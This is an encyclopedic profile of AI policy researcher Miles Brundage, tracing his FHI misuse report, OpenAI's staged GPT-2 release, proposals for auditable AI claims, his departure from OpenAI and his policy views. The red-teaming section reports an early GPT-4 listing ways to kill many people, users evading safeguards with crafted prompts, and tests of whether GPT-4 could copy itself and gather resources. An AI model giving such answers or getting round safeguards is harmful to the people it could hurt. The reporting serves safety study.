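# Miles Brundage: AI policy work at the Future of Humanity Institute, at OpenAI and in independent auditing

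## Who is Miles Brundage, and what did he work on at the Future of Humanity Institute?

Miles Brundage is a researcher in AI policy, the study of how governments, companies and scientists should handle artificial intelligence. He runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates for outside auditors to check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. Before that he spent six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). At FHI he was first author of a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI.

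Brundage came to AI policy from energy policy. He lists a political science degree from George Washington University, then two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research, then a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology. His interest in AI dates from about 2012, according to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017). He studied solar power and biofuels and took a few AI classes on the side. FHI offered him a fellowship just after he defended his dissertation proposal. He held it from 2016 to 2018 while working on the doctorate, which he finished in 2019. He joined OpenAI in 2018 and left in 2024. *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists him as the current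 executive director of AVERI and a member of the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Brundage thinks the term is misleading because it suggests a single threshold. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI currently available. His 2026 paper on auditing limits the term to systems no more than about a year behind the best. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends, as with a program that finds software flaws, which can help both thieves and the engineers who fix those flaws.

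### AI policy at FHI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to work on large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he admits is not impartial, that FHI spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central after 2009, when a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

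FHI's policy research followed from a worry that even if technical work showed how to build safe AI, competition might push developers not to build and deploy it that way. Three FHI researchers modeled this as a race and found that a winner-takes-all prize can lead developers to favor haste over prudence. FHI's Strategic AI Research Center, where Brundage held his fellowship, opened in 2016. A year later Allan Dafoe started the Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team and became independent of the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

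FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Sandberg blames Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, quoted in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute described "increasing administrative headwinds." Both the statement and Sandberg's history give the institute's side of the dispute.

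Brundage's own research there examined how AI might develop and what policy would suit each scenario. He ran workshops for academics from the US, Europe and China, companies such as Google, and digital rights campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He also co-authored a 2017 survey of deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Miles Brundage* lists a 2018 paper, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, on what the usual performance scores leave out. His best-known work of the period came from a workshop on misuse.

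### The report on malicious use

On February 19 and 20, 2017, Brundage and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired a meeting in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence." Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave background talks, and the participants then split into groups to invent attacks and then defenses. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defenses looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others turned the notes and a further year of research into a draft, which they circulated to all the attendees.

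The result was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a 100-page report published in February 2018. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). They are listed in order of contribution, with Brundage first. His co-authors included Dafoe, as well as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. Another co-author, Helen Toner, was then at the funder Open Philanthropy and later sat on OpenAI's board.

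*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or looked plausible within five years. It excluded accidents, mass unemployment and races in which developers cut back on safety, though it called such threats "real, important, and urgent."

The argument starts from the properties of AI that matter to an attacker. AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is," so researchers cannot simply avoid building systems that can be used for harm. Trained systems are often efficient, meaning they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning they can do more of it with more computing power or more copies. Facial recognition is both, because once a system exists, applying it to another camera costs far less than hiring another analyst. AI can also outperform people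 at some tasks, and it lets attackers stay anonymous and far from their victims. It spreads quickly, since outsiders reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. AI systems also have unusual weaknesses. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign may cause a car's software to misidentify it.

From these properties Brundage and colleagues derived three changes, all on the condition that defenders fail to prepare.

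- **Existing threats expand.** Cheap, scalable tools let more people attack, more often, and make it worthwhile to go after victims who previously weren't worth the trouble. Distance may also weaken inhibition. Even military drone operators, who must watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and an autonomous weapon would spare its user the watching.
- **New threats appear.** Most people cannot mimic a stranger's voice, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might do both. Defenders who adopt AI also take on its weaknesses. If one server directs many robots, a single intrusion could make all of them fail together.
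- **The typical attack changes character.** It becomes more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

### The phishing example

Phishing is the clearest example of this reasoning. An ordinary phishing message is generic, goes to huge numbers of people and fools very few of them. Spear phishing uses personal details to pose as, say, a colleague of the victim. It works much better, but someone has to pick the target, research their contacts and write something plausible. Attackers therefore choose between many poor attempts and a few good ones.

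Suppose, for illustration, that a tailored message costs $100 in skilled labor and succeeds one time in ten. The attacker breaks even only on victims who will yield at least $1,000. If software does the same work for $1, the break-even point drops to $10. Even if the software fools only one person in fifty, the break-even point is still only $50. Brundage made this point when the report came out, warning in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* of abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour." The report claimed only that AI would make the trade-off less acute, not that it would eliminate it.

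Brundage and his colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that there was little evidence on attacks using AI. Well-meaning researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had demonstrated a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and got a high rate of clicks. Brundage and his colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of a real attack using AI, although 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected such attacks within a year.

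### Digital, physical and political security

The same reasoning applies to the report's other domains, though the prospects for defense differ. In digital security, which covers attacks on computer systems, defenders can automate too, and a large provider can protect millions of people at once, as Google does with its spam filter.

Physical security was harder because drones and the software to guide them were getting cheaper and more widespread, while radar, nets and interceptors remained expensive and mostly protected airports and military bases. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which slips in among a ministry's own machines and detonates beside the finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to a shop that sold it for cash, but get no further. Controlling sales looked more practical for hardware than for software, partly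 because one company, DJI, held about 70% of the world's consumer drone market.

Political security meant a society's ability to hold truthful public debate and govern itself. The report warned of forged video, personalized propaganda and, above all, surveillance. Many authoritarian states could already collect data on most citizens but could not afford to use it efficiently, and AI cuts the cost of sifting through it. The report has the least to offer in this domain, since nearly all the remedies it lists, such as authenticating images or teaching critical thinking, require a democracy willing to adopt them.

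*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reached no firm conclusion on whether attack or defense would win overall, and acknowledged many disagreements among its authors. They did expect people to be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. Some of this caution did not reach the public. Cussins wrote without qualification that AI-enabled attacks "will outpace traditional cyberattacks", although the report had made its forecasts depend on what defenders did. The report was widely covered, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on it mentions hundreds of news providers.

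### How the forecasts have fared

The report's five-year period ended in February 2023, but a co-author told the University of Cambridge that it covered the next five to ten years, which would extend the period to 2028. Misuse in 2025 and 2026 fits the report's forecast only if the longer period is used.

The forecasts about capability have held up best. Voice cloning is now an ordinary commercial service, and chatbots can write fluent messages in languages their users don't speak, which the report specifically predicted for spear phishing. Attacks have also now been documented. By 2025, AI companies were publishing accounts of criminals and state-backed groups who had used their models for phishing and malicious code. Existing threats have therefore expanded, as the report predicted.

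It is much harder to judge how far they have expanded. Brundage and colleagues noted that even a successful phishing campaign may leave no sign of whether AI, simple automation or a person did the work. They also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace. If they were right, part of the evidence for their other predictions is hidden, and published cases include only the misuse that somebody caught.

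The more spectacular physical attacks had not happened by the first deadline. No cleaning robot had killed a minister, and nobody had crashed a fleet of driverless cars by tampering with what they see. But "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" offered its scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might prove technically impossible within five years, so these misses should not count for much against it, and it deserves little credit for the scenarios that came true.

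### Whether to publish less

The four recommendations were general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of the problem, above all red teaming, in which a team deliberately attacks a system to find its faults. More kinds of people should join the discussion. The first two recommendations were meant to keep officials who don't understand the technology from writing poor rules, and to keep researchers from avoiding the subject for fear of tarnishing their field or inviting such rules.

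AI researchers commonly published their methods and often their code. Among the report's topics for further research, Brundage and colleagues included the more contentious question of whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result, as computer security researchers do when they give a company time to repair a flaw before announcing it. They treated openness as a scale, from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the algorithm, to full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The more a researcher releases, the less skill and computing power a stranger needs to reproduce the result.

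They suggested that researchers could act on this by assessing the risks of a finding before publishing it, or by sharing sensitive work only with organizations that meet security and ethical standards. A company could also let customers use a system over the internet without giving them a copy, which would allow it to limit the speed of use and cut off abusers. Their example of an ability that might be too risky to publish in full was imitating a particular person's voice.

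Brundage and his co-authors accepted most of the case for open publication, which is that researchers build on one another's results, outsiders find mistakes, and security specialists need access to dangerous tools to defend against them. They argued that restriction should be an exception, and that it might do little harm if it covered only a handful of papers, as in biotechnology. If it became common, the field would need institutions that hold back a result until safeguards exist while letting its discoverers keep the credit. They also insisted that anyone who withholds work should give public reasons, because a company could cite the risk of misuse when it was really protecting its commercial position.

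That answer addresses the drawbacks of secrecy better than it addresses whether secrecy works. The authors conceded that limits on sharing code would not fully succeed, since some people would ignore them and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted. The limits would mainly hinder less capable attackers. Providing access through a central provider concentrates power in that provider, and some workshop participants considered such concentration the greatest danger from AI. The report also leaves open whether anyone can confidently predict which abilities are especially prone to abuse, and a rule of rare exceptions is hard to apply without such predictions.

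OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by Clark, Amodei and their colleague Michael Page, named selective sharing and risk assessment before publication as possible solutions. Brundage joined the company that year. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smaller versions.

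## What did he do at OpenAI?

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its Policy team. He later became Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board. He uses "AGI readiness" to mean the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists the three jobs in this order but doesn't date the last two. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

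Brundage managed people for part of his time at OpenAI, which makes it harder to separate his own work from his teams'. He was an author of OpenAI's 2019 publications on GPT-2 and first author of a 2020 report on checking AI companies' claims. He credits the teams he led with the company's external red teaming and first system cards.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue with about a page of fairly coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced the model on February 14 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would not publish the full version because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse,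 spam and phishing messages. These were among the dangers that Brundage and his co-authors had described a year earlier in their report on malicious use.

OpenAI released a much smaller version. It held back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training and needs in order to run. The company called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

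The February post set no schedule for releasing the rest. OpenAI introduced staged release in an update that May, which listed Brundage as first author (he was sixth of seven on the original post). The company would publish larger versions step by step, looking for misuse after each one, and share the biggest versions privately with outside researchers before releasing them to the public.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (learned numbers) | What OpenAI published with it |
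|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a model-sharing agreement other organizations could reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, describes the whole release process and the accompanying research.

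Four universities took part. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Cornell also had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

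The Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that these copies could produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect text from versions of GPT-2 retrained on a particular subject.

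OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If a website received a million posts, 1,000 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time in both directions would catch 950 of the fakes but also flag about 50,000 posts by real people. Only about one flagged post in 50 would be fake. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

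After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Many AI researchers had expected this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that academic critics called the warnings overblown or disingenuous. Some suspected a publicity stunt, because OpenAI had let selected journalists try a demo of the model it was withholding. One AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model.

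Little misuse was observed during the nine months, but that doesn't settle whether the critics were right. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The delay did not keep the technology scarce. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI still finished the staged release, to give the field a complete example of one. The clearest gain was the research, much of which required access to versions that the public didn't yet have.

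Two further weaknesses of staged release became clear later. One is that a model's weights can leak. Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The other is that the developer chooses who gets early access, so researchers may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early testers and that independent audits take place during the release.

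### The dispute of March 2025

Six years later, OpenAI gave a different account of the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, all developers could do was practice for the jump by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power," as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it, which it calls iterative deployment.

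Brundage, who had left the previous October, praised most of the document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He wrote on X that the release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said that none of OpenAI's caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and that many security experts had thanked the company for being cautious.

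His larger objection was about the burden of proof. He thought the passage treated concerns as alarmist and implied that the company would keep releasing products unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers." He called this a very dangerous way to think about advanced AI.

Brundage has the better case about OpenAI's motives in 2019. In its February post, OpenAI justified withholding the model by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and didn't mention a leap to AGI. His case for calling the release incremental is weaker, because OpenAI announced its plan for stages only in May. The company was also partly rehearsing for the future, since it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study for later decisions about publication. But a developer can want such a rehearsal and still expect progress to be gradual.

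OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, though it seems to have edited the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model" and its caution was "disproportionate." The current text has "initially didn't release" and "outsized" instead. The edit makes clear that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, but keeps the explanation Brundage disputed.

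Mowshowitz argued that the fears look silly only in hindsight. In 2019 nobody knew what a model like GPT-2 would do in public, and the critics wanted OpenAI to publish the weights at once, which would have been irreversible. Robert Trager of Oxford's AI governance initiative raised a related difficulty with the newer policy. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each model differs only slightly from the last. If the next model is much more capable, experience with the current one is a poor guide to its dangers, and waiting for evidence of harm becomes riskier.

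### Making developers' promises checkable

Critics who suspected a publicity stunt in 2019 could not test the full model, and OpenAI had no good way to prove its sincerity. Brundage was already working on the broader problem of trust in AI development. In April 2019 he took part in a San Francisco workshop on the subject, which led to a report a year later. The report had 59 authors, and he was one of five leads who contributed equally.

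In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) began with the ethical principles that more than 80 AI organizations had published. Such principles aren't binding, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a company follows them. The authors pointed out that people who board airplanes rely on the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than on the manufacturer's advertised commitment to safety. AI had little that was comparable.

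"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be proved false and can be tested against evidence. A promise to handle users' data according to a published procedure is much better than a promise to act in society's interests, which is too vague to check. The paper borrowed a method from nuclear and aviation safety that breaks a case into a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two, so that a skeptic can challenge any of the three. For example, a hospital supplier might claim that its model does not reveal patients' records. The evidence could be a series of failed attempts to extract them, and the argument would explain why those attempts were as good as a real attacker's.

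The report contains ten recommendations in three groups. One group, institutional mechanisms, affects people's incentives and makes their conduct easier to see. The main example is third-party auditing, in which an independent body gets secure access to a company's private information and checks the company's claims. Brundage and his colleagues also recommended red teaming, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about AI incidents.

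Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system. An audit trail, for instance, is a log of how people designed and tested a system and what it did in operation, like an aircraft's flight recorder. After a driverless car crashes, investigators could use the log to trace what went wrong. The other two software recommendations were research on interpretability, which seeks to explain how a model reaches its answers, and better tools to protect the data that models learn from.

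For hardware, the report recommended that at least one AI lab measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, as a trial. With such figures, auditors might notice that a company owned far more computing power than its audited project had used, and ask what the rest was being used for. Brundage and colleagues also wanted security features built into AI chips, and public money to give academics enough computing power to test companies' claims.

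Auditing could also ease competition between developers. Suppose two companies would each rather spend three months testing a new model than rush it out, provided the other does the same. Both promise to test, but neither can check on the other, so each suspects that its rival will skip the tests and launch first, and is tempted to do so itself. An auditor both companies trust could examine confidential records at each and confirm that the tests took place, without revealing trade secrets. Both would then have less reason to hurry. Brundage had written about this kind of cooperation in 2019 with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield, and the 2020 report warned that claims nobody can check could worsen a "race to the bottom."

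This works only if each company is willing to be careful when its rival is. A company that would cut corners anyway needs a different incentive, and Brundage and colleagues accepted that verification alone could not provide it. They wanted private auditing to complement government regulation.

They also left most of the practical questions open. There were no established methods for auditing AI systems, someone would have to pay for the audits, and auditors would need incentives to be honest. One suggestion was a regulatory market, in which a government sets the required level of safety and private organizations compete to design the oversight to achieve it. They formally recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and fund audits. A harder problem is that narrow claims are the easiest to verify. An auditor can confirm a model's score on a particular safety test much more easily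 than confirm that the model is safe, which is what the public wants to know. Brundage's 2026 paper on auditing covers these questions in much more detail.

### Red teaming and system cards

Brundage says his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program and led the work on the company's first several system cards. In *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, McKay credits him with leading both, but the article draws on Brundage's announcement and adds little independent evidence.

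In external red teaming, people from outside the company attack a model before its release. The main reason for involving outsiders, given in the 2020 report, is that people who didn't build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. A system card is the developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Both practices had forerunners in the GPT-2 release. Middlebury's propaganda experiments were a form of red teaming, and OpenAI published a "model card" describing some of GPT-2's biases and limits.

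The March 2023 card for GPT-4 shows how the two practices worked together. OpenAI had more than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and international security, test early versions of the model. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version listed several ways. OpenAI used the specialists' findings to train the model to refuse such requests, and the released version did refuse. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content, though users could still get around the safeguards with carefully worded prompts.

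One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without human help, and found that it could not do so effectively. But the group tested earlier versions, so its result did not fully cover the released model. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 name Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger as co-leads of the system card and Lama Ahmad as leader of the expert red teaming. Brundage's contribution is therefore best understood as building and managing the group that did the work.

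System cards give outsiders much more to examine than a statement of principles does. They still fall well short of the independent audits Brundage proposed in 2020, because the company chooses the testers, decides which problems to fix and writes the card.

OpenAI has kept both practices since he left. Its 2025 safety document lists external red teaming and system cards among its methods, and it still publishes system cards in 2026. It has largely stopped releasing models in order of size. Most of its models now run on its own servers, an option the 2018 report described. When it next published the weights of new language models, in August 2025, it released the larger and smaller versions on the same day. The safety document still includes the option of limiting a risky system to trusted users, which resembles the private sharing of GPT-2 in 2019.

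### Regulation and computing power

Brundage also co-wrote papers on what governments should do about AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that the most capable models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and the technology spreads quickly. It proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and enforcement powers, possibly including licenses. Brundage was one of 18 contributors listed after the six main authors. He had a larger part in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose first author was his OpenAI colleague Girish Sastry. It argued that computing hardware gives governments an unusually practical way to oversee AI. Large data centers are hard to hide, officials can count chips and stop particular buyers from getting them, and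 very few companies can make the most advanced ones. None of this is true of an algorithm, which anyone can copy once it is public. The paper also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

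## Why did he leave, and what did he mean by saying that nobody is ready for AGI?

Brundage announced on October 23, 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI, and left two days later. He had followed the company since December 2015, when he stayed up all night writing about the news of its founding. He called his last position there essentially his dream job. But in his farewell post that week, he wrote that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He gave several reasons and said it was hard to tell which mattered most.

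He didn't have time for some of the research he thought important, and he believed part of it would do more good coming from outside a company. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and its publications so closely examined, that he could not publish on every subject he cared about. He had helped draft several versions of the company's publication rules and still considered some limits reasonable, but they had become too much for him. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, took this to mean that OpenAI had placed ever tighter limits on his research. That goes a little beyond Brundage's post, which doesn't mention anyone tightening the rules or blocking a particular paper.

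He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. It is hard to judge an organization fairly while working with its people every day, and he was sure his analysis had been biased to some degree. He thought the public was right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake.

Finally, he felt he had done much of what he came to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. The rest of the problem lay outside the company, and he expected to be more useful there.

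### The readiness claim

Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and that the world wasn't ready either. He meant readiness for increasingly capable AI in general. His team had been working on a scale of AI levels.

Brundage didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his claim that nobody is ready for AGI. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it matters. He left open whether OpenAI and the world were on track, though he thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

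Brundage considered the company's readiness separately from the world's. A company is ready if it can responsibly handle the systems it builds. The world is ready if it can manage what such systems make possible, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. Either could be ready without the other. A responsible company cannot stop a rival from being careless, and Brundage expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years. A government could also pass sensible rules that no company yet knew how to meet.

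Brundage wrote that readiness for AGI in time would depend on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, what AI turned out to be capable of and how difficult it was to make safe. Culture mattered so much because the law left many choices to the people inside the companies. He considered the recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction. He accepted that commercial pressure encourages some kinds of safety, but thought it irresponsible to rely on that pressure for risks that are new, ambiguous, or unlikely but enormous.

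The claim that nobody is ready for AGI is hard to test, because Brundage did not say what would count as ready and did not publish the account of the gaps he had given to OpenAI's leaders. A company can accept the claim without committing itself to anything in particular, which may help explain why its leaders would accept it.

### What happened to his team

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when he left. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the remaining staff went to other teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment. In a parting message, reprinted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he told colleagues that people usually overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. He said they had an obligation to speak up, because OpenAI would make the wrong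 decisions if it gave in to groupthink.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy research, left later that year. She told colleagues that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she no longer saw a place at OpenAI for her kind of work. Some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. She also urged them to seriously consider that the company's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems it expected within the decade.

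OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. The company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

The economists ran into a problem like the one Brundage had described. At least two quit over what they saw as censorship, according to Wired reporting summarized in Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was turning into the company's propaganda arm. Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" and not merely publish research on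 hard subjects.

OpenAI may have continued much of this work under other names, but it twice dissolved a team focused on the company's mission as a whole, and people who had worked on such questions said they had less room for that work.

### Whether he left in protest

In Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the departure "yet another sign that OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead." Earlier events also supported a gloomy view of the company. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." Fortune (2024) reported in August that many AGI safety researchers had resigned, and Meyer put the loss at around half.

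Lovely also pointed to the timing, as OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, reportedly on condition that it restructure as a for-profit company. When OpenAI first set up a profit-making arm in 2019, Brundage wrote that its nonprofit status was part of what drew him there. The change worried him, but he was reassured partly because so many colleagues had already raised the same concern. By 2024 most of those colleagues had probably left. Lovely looked up four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors still worked there, though he conceded that five years is a very long time at a startup.

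Meyer suggested a more ordinary explanation. Brundage's job had once covered safety testing methods and current AI governance questions, but had narrowed to preparing for AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior policy people with backgrounds in government and politics. Meyer wrote that losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, though Brundage hadn't said so and did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

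Brundage's own account was much friendlier to OpenAI. He wrote that working there was among the most useful things most people could hope to do, and that in many or most cases they should take the chance. He thought this was especially true of safety and security jobs, but also true of product work if the people doing it used their influence to make the company more careful. OpenAI said it was excited to learn from his independent work. It offered to support his planned nonprofit with money, credits for using its models, and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not ask to review his research before publication. He was grateful but had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

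Lovely allowed that Brundage might have few complaints, but also suggested that he might have chosen not to air them. Someone who attacks a company publicly on resigning puts pressure on it, but also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. If Brundage thought OpenAI's culture could still improve, he had a reason to keep quiet about his frustrations. This theory is hard to test, because he would have written much the same post whether he was contented or being tactful. Altman and Kwon both commented on a draft, which may have softened it further. Brundage later criticized OpenAI openly, notably in the 2025 dispute over GPT-2, but this doesn't establish what he thought in October 2024. The evidence that he was frustrated over publishing is stronger than the evidence that he resigned in protest.

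### His views on policy

Brundage thought AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to act with more urgency. A few years earlier, he had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that forecasting AI wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. He reasoned that many of the right policies were the same whatever the exact timeline. By 2024 he had changed his mind, because he had concluded that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent. His example was the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. He thought somebody therefore had to explain credibly why AI was urgent, and that measurements of what AI could do, and projections from them, would be most persuasive.

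He also opposed the idea that democracies should race autocratic countries to build advanced AI. Obsolete notes that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both promoted this idea in some form. Brundage argued that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes each side more likely to cut corners on safety, and makes an attack on Taiwan more likely because so many advanced chips come from there. He thought Western countries would very likely stay well ahead of China, but that this lead would not remove the danger, because autocratic countries still had enough computing power and technical skill to build very sophisticated systems. The West would still need their cooperation, so he wanted it to find ways to show that its AI did not threaten other countries' safety or the survival of their governments.

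This is a good argument against expecting a race to settle the matter. It is less convincing as a reason to give up a lead, since a comfortable lead would let a country slow down at a dangerous moment, which it might not dare to do if it were behind. Brundage knew that many people would find his position naive, and replied that cooperation had often been essential in managing catastrophic risks. He had few concrete proposals for achieving it. One was to give several countries a veto over very large uses of computing power, which he admitted might be hard to put into practice.

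Brundage also thought that AI could, within years, produce enough growth for people to retire early and live well, provided governments distributed the gains fairly. He worried that until then, some people who badly needed work wouldn't be able to find it. He also expected the gap between free and paid AI to widen.

Two months after leaving, he was more alarmed. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* (December 2024), he wrote that AI better than people at nearly every cognitive task was almost certain to arrive in the next few years, though he admitted he had no airtight argument for this. He had also decided that security should come first, because nobody can govern a technology if thieves can copy it. He wrote that by the end of 2025, the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and far more technical expertise in government, companies needed much better safety practices, and countries needed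 to make progress on rules for military AI.

In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Brundage argued that superhuman AI would be cheaper and easier to build than most people expected, and that nobody would have a monopoly on it. In an April article with Grace Werner, he concluded that countries had to balance competition with cooperation. In May he argued that AI policy focused too much on individual models and too little on how a company as a whole handles safety and security.

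### The claim in 2026

AI has become much more capable. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

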